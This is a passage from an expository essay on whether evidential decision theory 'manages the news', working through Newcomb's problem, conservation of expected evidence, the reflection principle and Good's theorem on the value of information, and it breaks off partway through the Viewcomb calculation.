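# Is evidential decision theory counterintuitive? Expected evidence, updating and Transparent Newcomb's problem

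## Evidential decision theory and the complaint that it manages the news

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her doing it, which is roughly the act she would be gladdest to learn that she does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who set the theory out in 1965, describes it in a later chapter, *Decision*, as an account of preference as conditional expected utility. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), is the view that she chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed her beliefs about whatever the act cannot cause. The two theories agree about most everyday choices, since an act that is good news is usually good news because of its effects. They disagree when an act is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it. Critics of EDT have focused on those cases for half a century.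 They complain that an agent who follows the theory arranges to hear good news when she could be making things better.

### Credences and the two formulas

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1. Her credences, written P, obey the axioms of probability, so her credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. The conditional probability of h given e, written P(h | e), is P(h & e) divided by P(e), if P(e) is above zero. It measures how likely h is, supposing e is true.

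Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with credence 1/2 in each. The credence that the first toss lands heads is 3/4, and the credence that the first two tosses both land heads is 5/8. So the probability of heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is 5/8 ÷ 3/4 = 5/6, up from 3/4. The first toss doesn't affect the second; it is only evidence about which coin is being tossed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a coin of unknown bias to make this point, and much of the dispute over EDT is about whether such evidence should count in a decision.

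Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, the agent replaces each credence P(h) with P(h | e) when she learns e. If she sees the first toss land heads, her credence in heads on the second toss becomes 5/6. She could have calculated 5/6 beforehand by supposing that the first toss lands heads, and conditionalization is the further step of adopting it as her credence once she has seen heads. Supposing and learning are easy to confuse, but EDT by itself requires only supposing.

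A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of a share with an expected value of $46. An investor with a policy of paying more than that can be highly confident of losing money in the long run.

The weights used to evaluate a choice have to depend on the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after study at 1, failing after study at −8, passing without study at 5 and failing without study at −2. She might reason that not studying is better whether she passes or fails, and so better overall. But her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. With those weights, the expected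 value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

That calculation is an instance of the evidential formula. For an act A and possible states of the world s,

V(A) = Σ P(s | A) × u(s, A), summing over the states s.

V(A) is the news value of A: how well the agent should expect things to go, on the news that she does A. EDT is the rule to maximize V. The states can be any list of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities, as long as a state and an act together settle everything that the agent cares about. Every such list yields the same V(A), so an evidentialist never has to work out which states her act influences. Many philosophers find that attractive, because causation is a much murkier notion than conditional probability. (Bertrand Russell wanted the word "cause" out of philosophy altogether.)

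The causal formula needs the notion. Let each K be a full specification of the things that the act cannot influence, such as the past. Then

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K, A), summing over the specifications K.

If K and A together leave the outcome open, u(K, A) is itself an expected utility, averaged over whatever the act does influence. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) write both theories in this form in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, and the only difference is that the evidential formula has P(K | A) where the causal one has P(K). The two probabilities are equal if an act gives no evidence about anything outside the agent's influence. This is true in the student's case, provided that her decision to study tells her nothing about, say, her own talent.

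Causalists have written their formula in several ways. Robert Stalnaker gave an early version in a 1972 letter, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He weights each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, this would happen", which can differ from the probability of the outcome given A. The differences between these versions don't affect the case that follows.

### Newcomb's problem

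The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor forecast her choice. If he forecast one-boxing, he put the million in the opaque box, and if he forecast two-boxing, he left it empty. Nothing she does now changes what is inside. She knows all this, and she also knows that the predictor is 99% accurate, meaning that his forecast has a 99% probability of being right given either choice. Assume that she cares only about money and values each dollar equally.

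| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The news values are:

V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidentialist takes one box, by a wide margin. She would do so even if the predictor were barely better than a coin toss. By the condition in David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), one-boxing has the higher news value whenever her credence in the million given one-boxing exceeds her credence in it given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the small prize divided by the large one. The predictor therefore has to be more than 50.05% accurate.

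A causalist gets the opposite answer. Let q be the agent's present credence that the opaque box is full. Her act cannot influence the contents, so the causalist uses q to calculate the expected utility of both acts. U(one-box) is then $1,000,000 × q, and U(two-box) is $1,000 more, whatever q is.

The dominance argument for two-boxing supports that verdict without using any probabilities. The opaque box is either full or empty, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case. The agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and who can signal which choice would be better for the agent. She would signal "take both" whether the box were full or empty. The agent therefore knows her advice without seeing the signal, and it looks perverse to go against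 it.

But the student argued from dominance too, and her argument was bad because her states (passing and failing) depended on her act. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the act. The two camps disagree about which kind of independence matters, so each thinks the other has made the student's mistake. "Full" and "empty" are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it, since the credence in a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. An evidentialist could redraw the table with the states "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", which have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 on either choice. Neither act then dominates, because one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 if the forecast is right, while one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing $1,001,000 if it is wrong. A causalist will answer that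 these are the states that depend on the act, because the forecast is already in place and the agent's choice settles whether it is right.

The same dispute arises without a predictor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two suspects must separately confess or stay silent. A suspect who confesses gets 5 years if the other confesses and none if the other stays silent. A suspect who stays silent gets 8 years if the other confesses and 1 year if the other stays silent. Confessing is therefore better for her whatever the other does. Suppose she is 80% confident that the other, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice as her. Counting each year as −1, the news value of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and that of silence is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4. The evidentialist stays silent and the causalist confesses, for the same reasons as before.

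### Managing the news

Stalnaker's letter already contains the complaint. If doing A would be evidence for some desirable state but would do nothing to bring it about, he writes, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing A. He adds that an agent who has just taken both boxes should bet that she will not find the million, and that if she had taken one box, she should have bet that she would. At 99% accuracy, the fair odds are 99 to 1 against the million if she takes both boxes and 99 to 1 in its favour if she takes one. Choosing differently would have changed only these odds, because the contents of the box were already fixed.

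Philosophers still quote Lewis's version of the charge, from a 1981 paper reprinted in an anthology as Lewis (1988), *Causal decision theory*. Lewis found the evidential theory simple, elegant and powerful, and thought that it does well enough in most cases. In Newcomb problems, though, he wrote that it "commends an irrational policy of managing the news", by which he meant getting good news about matters over which the agent has no control. One-boxing gives the agent a reason to believe that she is about to be rich, but it cannot put the million in the box, and it costs her $1,000. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow gives the causalists' objection in a more general form, that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when those acts leave the world worse than the alternatives would.

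Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that Newcomb's problem can support the charge that EDT manages the news. An agent who asks how well she would do by one-boxing cares only about the possibilities in which she one-boxes, and the probability of a full box among those is P(full | one-box). Weighting outcomes by that probability then looks like an ordinary way to evaluate an option. They also point to functional decision theory, on which the agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure, which the predictor may have copied, were to give one output or another. Its followers also one-box, but not for the good news it would bring, so one-boxing alone doesn't show that an agent is managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein still think that EDT manages the news, but they rely on a different case to show it. They seem to be right about Newcomb's problem. Lewis's phrase describes what is wrong with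 the evidentialist's reason if two-boxing is correct, but someone who isn't already persuaded that it is can accept nearly all of the description and still one-box, so the charge seems to add little to the dominance argument.

Evidentialists first respond by pointing to the results, asking two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers can expect to average $990,000 each and two-boxers $11,000. Everyone can see this in advance, and money is the only aim.

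Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The million was almost never there when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The textbook compares this to air travel, where people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by upgrading. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have got nothing by one-boxing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a causalist can even grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, since the disposition would prompt the favourable forecast. She denies only that one-boxing is rational once the forecast has been made.

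Lewis did not think that this reply defeats the taunt. He asked whether a predictor could announce that he will leave the million for whichever choice is irrational by evidentialists' standard. Suppose one-boxing is irrational because it has the lower news value. Then the predictor fills the box when he forecasts one-boxing, which makes one-boxing strong evidence of a million and gives it the higher news value after all. The same reasoning shows that two-boxing can't be the irrational choice. If the acts tie, neither is irrational and he never fills the box, so two-boxing wins by $1,000 and the acts don't tie after all. No such predictor is therefore possible. People can be richly rewarded for flouting EDT only by surprise, whereas Newcomb's predictor openly rewards people for flouting CDT. Evidentialists can therefore consistently treat foreseeable riches as a mark of rational choice, and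 causalists can consistently deny that they are. Lewis, with some regret, called it a standoff.

### Three diagnoses

"Managing the news" could name several different faults, and they call for different repairs.

Managing the news might be a mathematical fault. A one-boxer seems to raise her own expectation of a million just by choosing, which may violate the tower rule of probability. Under that rule, an expectation equals the average of the expectations conditional on each possible observation. If evidentialists break it, their expected values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing cannot both come from one coherent set of credences, and there is no need to argue about causation.

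The fault might instead lie in when the agent chooses. In the standard Newcomb's problem, she learns nothing between the prediction and her choice. In Transparent Newcomb's problem, she can see into both boxes before she chooses, including the one that was opaque. Once she conditionalizes on what she sees, her credence that this box is full is either 1 or 0, and it is the same whichever act she supposes. V(two-box) therefore exceeds V(one-box) by $1,000, whether the box is full or empty. EDT's formula is the same in both problems, and only her credences differ. Someone who thinks EDT is sound and that the trouble comes from choosing by updated beliefs will defend one-boxing when the box is opaque, and will try to fix the transparent case by having the agent settle her choice before she looks.

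Lewis and Stalnaker think EDT goes wrong because it neglects causation. They consider one-boxing a mistake even when the agent cannot see inside the box, and they would weight each possible state K of the things the agent cannot influence by P(K) rather than P(K | A), where A is the act. If they are right, EDT should also fail without a predictor or a transparent box, whenever an act and a misfortune share a cause but the act does not cause the misfortune. The usual example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer.

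## The tower rule and conservation of expected evidence

Two identities determine whether a one-boxer's confidence in the million rests on bad arithmetic. Both follow from the definition of conditional probability, and her credences can satisfy both.

### The two identities

Suppose that exactly one of a list of possible observations e is true. Then for any hypothesis h,

P(h) = Σ P(e) × P(h | e), summing over the observations e.

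Since h can be true only together with one of the observations, P(h) = Σ P(h & e). Each P(h & e) equals P(e) × P(h | e) by the definition of conditional probability, so P(h) = Σ P(e) × P(h | e).

An agent who conditionalizes will have credence P(h | e) after observing e, so the sum on the right is the credence in h that she should expect to have afterwards, and it equals her current credence. In the earlier example, the coin is either fair or two-headed. If the first toss lands heads, which has probability 3/4, her credence in heads on the second toss rises from 3/4 to 5/6. If it lands tails, which has probability 1/4, the coin must be fair, and her credence falls to 1/2. The fall is three times as large as the rise but a third as likely, so the average is still 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/4.

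*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky 2007) gave this identity its name. Its example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also treated a good life as proof, because they said witches feigned virtue. They did the same with fear and calm in prison. But if every possible observation raised the credence in guilt, the expected later credence would be higher than the present one, which the identity rules out. So if a good life is evidence that a woman is a witch, a wicked life must be evidence that she isn't.

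The identity restricts only the average. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of someone about to see how a die has landed. Her credence that it isn't a six is 5/6, and she is 5/6 sure that this credence is about to rise to 1. The 1/6 chance that it will fall to 0 exactly offsets the probable rise.

The corresponding identity for news values is

V(A) = Σ P(e | A) × V(A & e), summing over the observations e,

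where V(A & e) is the expected utility conditional on her doing A and e's being true. The proof applies the identity for credences to the credences conditional on A, so that P(s | A) = Σ P(e | A) × P(s | A & e) for each state s. Multiplying both sides by u(s, A) and adding up over the states gives V(A) on the left and the weighted sum of the V(A & e) on the right. The weights are the probabilities of the observations given the act, P(e | A), and not the plain P(e). Most of what follows depends on that difference.

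*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats this identity as an axiom about how desirable any proposition is, and credits the axiom to Jeffrey. On that account, an act's news value is its desirability. Causalists then have to accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose the less desirable of two available acts, which at first seems to favour EDT.

An exercise in the same textbook illustrates the identity. An agent is choosing between party A and party B, and she would rather avoid Bob. There is a 50% chance that Bob finds out where she is going and follows her. Otherwise he picks a party at random. Party A is worth 1 to her with Bob there and 5 without him, and party B is worth 0 with him and 3 without him. If Bob finds out, going to A is worth 1 and going to B is worth 0. If he doesn't, going to A is worth (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and going to B is worth (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. So V(A) = 0.5 × 1 +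 0.5 × 3 = 2, and V(B) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Party A is better whether or not Bob finds out, and it is also better overall.

### Better either way, worse overall

In Newcomb's problem, let the possible observations be "full" and "empty". Given either one, the news value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. But in the identity for V, "full" has a weight of 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, which is why one-boxing came out ahead, $990,000 to $11,000.

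The gap of $979,000 has two parts. One-boxing loses $1,000 whatever the box holds. It also raises the probability that the box is full by 0.98, and the agent gets $1,000,000 more when it is full, which adds 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 to the expected payoff. An act can coherently be worse given each observation and better overall if it makes the better observation more probable.

If she used the same weights for both acts, as the causal formula does, the $980,000 would disappear and two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead, which is the dominance verdict. Anyone who reaches that verdict by averaging has assumed that the probability of a full box is the same for both acts.

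The assumption can lead to terrible decisions, as it did for the student who argued herself out of studying. Wells's *Evidence and Rationalization* describes a similar case, in which Al gets a little pleasure from smoking and believes that smoking causes cancer. If he assigns cancer the same probability whether or not he smokes, he should smoke. If he uses probabilities conditional on the act, he should abstain whenever smoking raises his probability of cancer by more than the ratio of the pleasure to the harm. Causalists agree that Al should abstain, and they object to using a fixed probability for cancer because his act influences it. They still insist on fixed probabilities for the contents of the box.

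Many people find it intuitive that an act is better if it is better whether or not some event occurs. The statistician Leonard Savage turned this intuition into the sure-thing principle in 1954. His example was a businessman considering buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew that one party was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the other was, so Savage concluded that he should buy without knowing. Savage's formal postulate is narrower. If two acts have the same consequences whenever an event does not occur, then the agent's preference between them should depend only on their consequences when it does. Savage used the postulate to define preference given an event, and the businessman's reasoning follows as a theorem.

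The theorem holds because of how Savage set up the problem. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the standard theory separates states, which are outside the agent's control and have probabilities, from acts, which have none. An act assigns a consequence to each state. The theory uses the same state probabilities for every act and has no place for P(e | A). Wells adds that Savage intended the states to be a privileged list, not any list the agent likes. This list is much like the causalists' specifications K of whatever the act can't influence, which makes Savage's theory an early form of CDT.

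For an evidentialist, the exact condition is that P(e | A) = P(e | B) for every observation e, where A and B are the acts under comparison. The party-goer meets it, because Bob is as likely to find out about one party as about the other. If the condition holds, the identity for V turns "better given each e" into "better overall" at once. If it fails, some observation is more probable given B than given A. Attach a large enough prize to that observation, payable whichever act she does, and a small bonus to A. A is then better given every observation and B is better overall. Newcomb's problem has this form, and at 99% accuracy the prize doesn't have to be anything like a million. Any prize above about $1,020 is enough to make one-boxing the better news. (The condition guarantees the inference for all payoffs. With a prize of $500 two-boxing would win anyway, even though the contents of the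 box still depend on the act in the evidential sense.)

Statisticians know the same reversal as Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Imagine that doctors gave a drug to 1,000 patients and withheld it from another 1,000, with these recoveries:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 270 of 900 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
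| All cases | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

Treated patients do better among both the severe and the mild cases, but they do far worse overall, because the doctors mostly gave the drug to people who were very ill. A thousand one-boxers and a thousand two-boxers would produce the same pattern. Two-boxers would get $1,000 more than one-boxers among those with a full box, and also among those with an empty one. But 990 of the one-boxers would have a full box, compared with only 10 of the two-boxers.

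A new patient should clearly take the drug, so the separate rows are the right guide for her. The total is the right guide for the student deciding whether to study, because studying affects whether she passes. The percentages look alike in both cases, and telling the cases apart takes causal knowledge, which causalists can fairly count in their favour. But an evidentialist can also recommend the drug. The doctors' decisions produced the correlation between treatment and severity, and if this patient makes up her own mind, her taking the drug is no sign that her case is severe. Her own P(severe | drug) then equals her P(severe), her weights are the same for both acts, and EDT favours the drug. This reasoning isn't available in Newcomb's problem, where the correlation covers the agent's own choice by stipulation. The two camps still disagree there about which weights to use, but neither has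 made a mistake in averaging.

### Raising one's own credence by choosing

Choosing might still seem to be a way of raising one's confidence at will. Conservation of expected evidence puts a limit on this once the agent's credences about her own choice come into the calculation. Let c be her credence, before she chooses, that she will take one box. By the identity,

P(full) = c × 0.99 + (1 − c) × 0.01.

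When she chooses, she learns what she has done, and her credence in a full box moves to 0.99 or 0.01.

| Credence c in one-boxing | P(full) before choosing | After one-boxing | After two-boxing | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.941 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.941 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | undefined | 0.99 |

On average, she expects no change in her credence. In the second row, one-boxing would raise it by 0.049 and two-boxing would lower it by 0.931, which is 19 times as much, but she considers one-boxing 19 times as likely. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay works out the same ratio for a predictor who never errs. In the last row, she was already sure that she would take one box, so she learns nothing by doing it.

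Yudkowsky wrote that no plan can lead an agent to expect, on average, to become more confident in a fixed proposition. A reader objected that an agent's own plans can be evidence. If people are more likely to do A when some hypothesis is true, an agent who plans to do A raises her credence in that hypothesis. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary study in which people who chew gum tend to have a gene that protects against cancer. He said that nobody can plan to raise her credence that she has the gene by starting to chew gum, and added that nearly all decision theorists reject EDT.

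Both of them seem to be partly right. If the correlation holds even among people who take up gum because of the study, and she wasn't already certain that she would chew, then chewing is evidence for the gene and should make her more confident that she has it, even though chewing doesn't cause her to have it. But before she knows whether she will chew, she can't expect her credence to rise. The possible rise if she chews and the possible fall if she doesn't cancel out in expectation, and if she already expects to chew, her current credence in the gene reflects that.

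An agent waits to see how a coin lands, but in Newcomb's problem she chooses which evidence she will get. Her credence that the opaque box contains the million will be 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes two. The identity holds in both situations because it concerns only averages over her present credences. A critic who finds it perverse to choose an act for what it indicates has a real complaint, but she needs a premise about what choices are for, which the probability axioms don't contain.

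Jeffrey's averaging rule shows how much news there is in an act. It is the identity for V applied to something the agent is certain of, namely that she will do one of the acts available to her:

V(status quo) = Σ P(A) × V(A), summing over the acts A.

The status quo is her situation before she learns what she will do. With c = 0.5 it is worth 0.5 × $990,000 + 0.5 × $11,000 = $500,500, so learning that she will one-box would be good news worth $489,500. With c = 0.95 the status quo is worth $941,050, and the good news is worth $48,950. As c approaches 1, the value of the good news approaches zero. However, V(one-box) − V(two-box) is $979,000 at every value of c between 0 and 1. An evidentialist compares the acts with each other and not with the status quo, so a committed one-boxer who knows herself well has as much reason to take one box as someone who has no idea what she will do. EDT therefore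 doesn't recommend "managing the news", if that means arranging pleasant surprises for oneself.

### Present credences and future ones

Strictly, conservation of expected evidence is about an agent's present conditional credences. It becomes a prediction about her future credences only if she expects to conditionalize. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle (1984) is directly about future credences. It requires that an agent's credence in h, given that her later credence in h will be r, be r, so her present credence should equal the average of the later credences she thinks she might have. Van Fraassen (1995) defended the principle again, this time without relying on Dutch books (sets of bets that an agent's credences lead her to accept and that are bound to lose her money), and extended it to people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the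 Reflection Principle*, added a backward-looking companion principle.

Reflection has well-known counterexamples, and *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds. In one, from David Christensen, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it can foresee having that credence, but she shouldn't adopt it now. In another, from William Talbott, a diner eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget the meal and have only a 10% credence that she ate spaghetti that evening. She should still be confident now that she is eating spaghetti.

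Briggs proves from the probability axioms and a few idealizing assumptions that an agent must obey reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalize and that what she learns will be true. The drug-taker and the diner can't be certain of this. For other agents, Briggs derives a correction that subtracts the amount by which the agent expects her later credence to overshoot her evidence. Suppose she is 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and certain that he will convince her of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, he is right with probability 0.95, since he has an even chance of guessing correctly if he doesn't know. Her later credence in heads will be 1, which is 0.05 too high, so her current credence in heads, given that she will become certain of it, should be 0.95.

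A one-boxer doesn't need the correction. She learns that she has one-boxed, conditionalizes on it, and ends up with a credence of 0.99, which was her credence conditional on one-boxing from the start. Unlike taking Christensen's drug, one-boxing isn't a way to raise a credence foreseeably and without evidence, at least for someone who counts her own choice as evidence about the box. Causalists also count it as evidence when they say what odds she should bet at afterwards.

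### Credences about one's own acts

These calculations assume that an agent has credences about what she will do while she is still deciding. Jeffrey's theory treats acts as propositions and gives them probabilities, but Savage's theory does not. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, think Savage's theory is right to leave these probabilities out, because an agent can't forecast an act while treating it as open to her choice. One argument is that the odds an agent will accept are supposed to measure her credences, but an agent who bets on her own act can make sure that she wins, so the odds she accepts don't measure how likely she thinks the act is.

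If Levi is right, there is no c, and neither the table of credences nor the value of the status quo makes sense during deliberation. That would not support the charge of bad arithmetic. An agent can raise her credence in a full box by choosing only if she has a credence to start from, and by the first identity that starting credence determines c. If P(full) is q, and the conditional credences are 0.99 and 0.01, then c has to be (q − 0.01)/0.98. The causalist's formula also contains q, so a causalist who accepts the predictor's accuracy and assigns a value to q also assigns a credence to her own choice. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't need a value for q, since two-boxing comes out better on her formula whatever q is.

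EDT needs only P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box). The usual definition derives these from unconditional credences, including credences about acts. But an evidentialist could treat conditional credences as basic, or keep the ones she had before deliberating. It seems that someone can know how reliable the predictor is without having any view about what she will do.

Another difficulty is that an agent's credences about her own acts change as she thinks. Huttegger discusses a model from Brian Skyrms in which the agent's credence in an act rises whenever that act currently has the higher expected utility. If her conditional credences about the box stay fixed, an evidentialist who starts at c = 0.5 will drift towards c = 1, and her credence in a full box will drift from 0.5 towards 0.99. An onlooker could predict this drift, so it resembles the foreseeable rises that conservation rules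 out, but the evidentialist observes nothing during it. She only works out what her own theory implies. Had she already known that she would follow EDT, her credence in a full box would have started near 0.99. The identities describe an agent who has already done this thinking, and the evidentialist's credences can still satisfy both of them at every moment of the drift.

The conditional credences needn't stay fixed either. In Huttegger's model, they converge as the agent learns about her leanings, until her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box and she takes both boxes. EDT's formula stays the same throughout. The case for one-boxing therefore depends on the premise that the choice remains strong evidence until the agent makes it, and the identities don't support that premise.

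### Acts of probability zero

If the agent is certain that she will take one box, her credence in two-boxing is zero, and calculating P(full | two-box) would require dividing by zero. V(two-box) is then undefined, as the missing entry in the table of credences shows. The averaging rule can't supply a value, because an act with probability zero adds nothing to the average whatever its V is. So an agent who is certain of her choice learns nothing from making it, and she can't justify it by comparing V for the two acts.

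Huttegger handles the same problem at the edge of his model by continuity. He lets the probability of the act approach zero and uses the limit of the conditional credence. If P(full | two-box) is 0.01 at every positive credence in two-boxing, its limit is also 0.01, and V(two-box) is still $11,000. Alternatives are to take conditional credence as basic, or to require a rational agent to give some positive credence to every act she could still perform.

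None of these repairs guarantees the low value of P(full | two-box) that the evidentialist wants. Suppose that the agent is almost certain to take one box. If she took two, the most likely explanation might be a last-second slip that no predictor could have foreseen. The predictor would then have predicted one-boxing as usual, so P(full | two-box) would be about 0.99, V(two-box) would be about $991,000, and two-boxing would beat one-boxing by $1,000. The standard problem excludes this by stipulating that the predictor is 99% accurate given either choice, however unlikely the choice is. For an agent who is almost certain what she will choose, that stipulation is a much stronger assumption than a good record of past predictions.

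With the stipulation in place, the values of $990,000 and $11,000 come from one coherent set of credences, and the agent uses them to make one choice at one time. Every term of the sum in the identity for V has the same act, so the identity gives the value of taking one box, or of taking both, whatever the box holds. An agent who sees the contents first compares V(one-box & full) with V(two-box & full), or the corresponding pair for an empty box. She can therefore prefer one-boxing now and know that she would prefer two-boxing after seeing the contents, whether the box is full or empty, without violating any axiom of probability. Whether a rational agent could have these preferences depends on principles about choosing at different times, which the axioms don't supply.

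## Good's theorem and the option of looking in the box

An agent who would take one box now, but two boxes after seeing inside the opaque box, has a reason not to look. If someone offers to open it before she chooses, then according to EDT she should refuse, and should even pay to stay ignorant. Critics often hold this against EDT, because Good's theorem seems to show that free information never worsens a rational agent's prospects.

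The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, in answer to A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should bother to make new observations. In *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), Skyrms traces the idea to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and finds a version of the proof in Savage's 1954 book.

### The proof

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses. The agent can bet on horse A, bet on horse B or not bet. A winning bet pays $1 and a losing bet costs $2. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, and horse B has a 3/4 chance if the sun shines. Before deciding, the agent can listen to an accurate weather report for free.

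| | Report of rain | Report of sun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | $0.25 | −$1.25 | −$0.50 |
| Bet on B | −$1.25 | $0.25 | −$0.50 |
| No bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best act for each report | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If she decides now, she has to pick one act for both kinds of weather, and her best choice is not to bet, which is worth $0. If she listens first, she can pick the best act for each, which is worth $0.25 on average. Good's theorem is that the average of the maxima (here $0.25) is always at least as great as the maximum of the averages (here $0).

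For the general proof, let EU(A) be the expected utility of act A, calculated with the same state probabilities P(s) for every act, as in Savage's theory. Let EU(A | e) be the same sum with P(s | e) in place of P(s).

1. By the tower rule, EU(A) = Σ P(e) × EU(A | e) for every act A, summing over the observations e.
2. Let B be the act with the highest expected utility now. Choosing now is then worth EU(B), which equals Σ P(e) × EU(B | e).
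3. If the agent looks and learns e, she will choose the act with the highest EU(A | e). Looking first is therefore worth Σ P(e) × max EU(A | e), where the maximum is over the acts.
4. B is still one of the acts after she learns e, so max EU(A | e) is at least EU(B | e), whatever e is.
5. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over the observations shows that looking first is worth at least EU(B).

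Looking is strictly better unless some act is best whatever she observes. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the informed agent to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each American state. Choosing the best regime for each state raises total income at least as much as any single regime for the whole country would.

People find step 4 of the proof obvious. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes Savage's version: "the person is free to ignore the observation." *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) likewise treats information as a tool that an agent can disregard if she expects it to mislead her. But in the proof, the value of looking depends on what the agent will do afterwards, not on what she could do, and the proof assumes that what she will do is at least as good as ignoring what she saw.

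Being able to ignore information also matters for agents whose evidence doesn't determine a single probability. According to a theorem in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can have negative value for such an agent if she has to act on the signal, but not if she can choose a policy that ignores it.

### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem requires that looking be free and that it change nothing the agent cares about except through her later choice. Skyrms's example of a failure comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a subtler example in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. A plot summary would tell her who the villain is, and she would then rather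 read the biography. She is right to refuse the summary even though it is free.

The example also shows how easy it is to misdescribe what an observation teaches. If the butler is the villain, the reader will enjoy the novel just as much, provided she doesn't know it. When she reads the summary, she learns that the butler did it and also that she now knows this, and only the second discovery ruins the book. If the possible observations in the proof are "the butler did it", "the gardener did it" and so on, they omit the fact that she now knows who did it.

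The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the best act by her new credences. Neth argues that hardly anyone should be certain of this, since it is an empirical prediction about one's own mind, which a stroke could falsify. In the horse race, suppose the agent thinks she might muddle the weather report and back the wrong horse, a bet worth −$1.25. If she thinks the chance of this is more than 1/6, the report has negative value for her and she should refuse to hear it, even if she would in fact have understood it perfectly.

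Good assumes that an observation tells the agent which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, so no two things she might learn can both be true. Ahmed and Salow deny that all observations are like this.

Finally, Good's proof uses the same probabilities throughout. The probability of a state doesn't depend on the act, and the probability of an observation doesn't depend on whether the agent looks or what she does afterwards. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the first condition, "act-state independence", among the theorem's requirements, along with dynamic consistency and a technical condition on probabilities over infinitely many possibilities. An evidentialist weights states by P(s | A), which generally depends on the act, so the theorem may not apply to her.

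### Viewcomb

The test case, which Wells calls Viewcomb, is Newcomb's problem except that the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor took this option into account. In Skyrms's description of the same case, the experimenter warns the agent that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get the offer to look.

Wells sets the accuracy at 60%. If the agent takes one box without looking, the news value is

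V(one-box unseen) = 0.6 × $1,000,000 + 0.4 × $0 = $600,000.

If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, for the sake of the extra $1,000. She can work this out in advance, so for her, looking is as strong a sign of two-boxing as two-boxing itself. That makes P(full | look) = P(full | two-box) = 0.4, and

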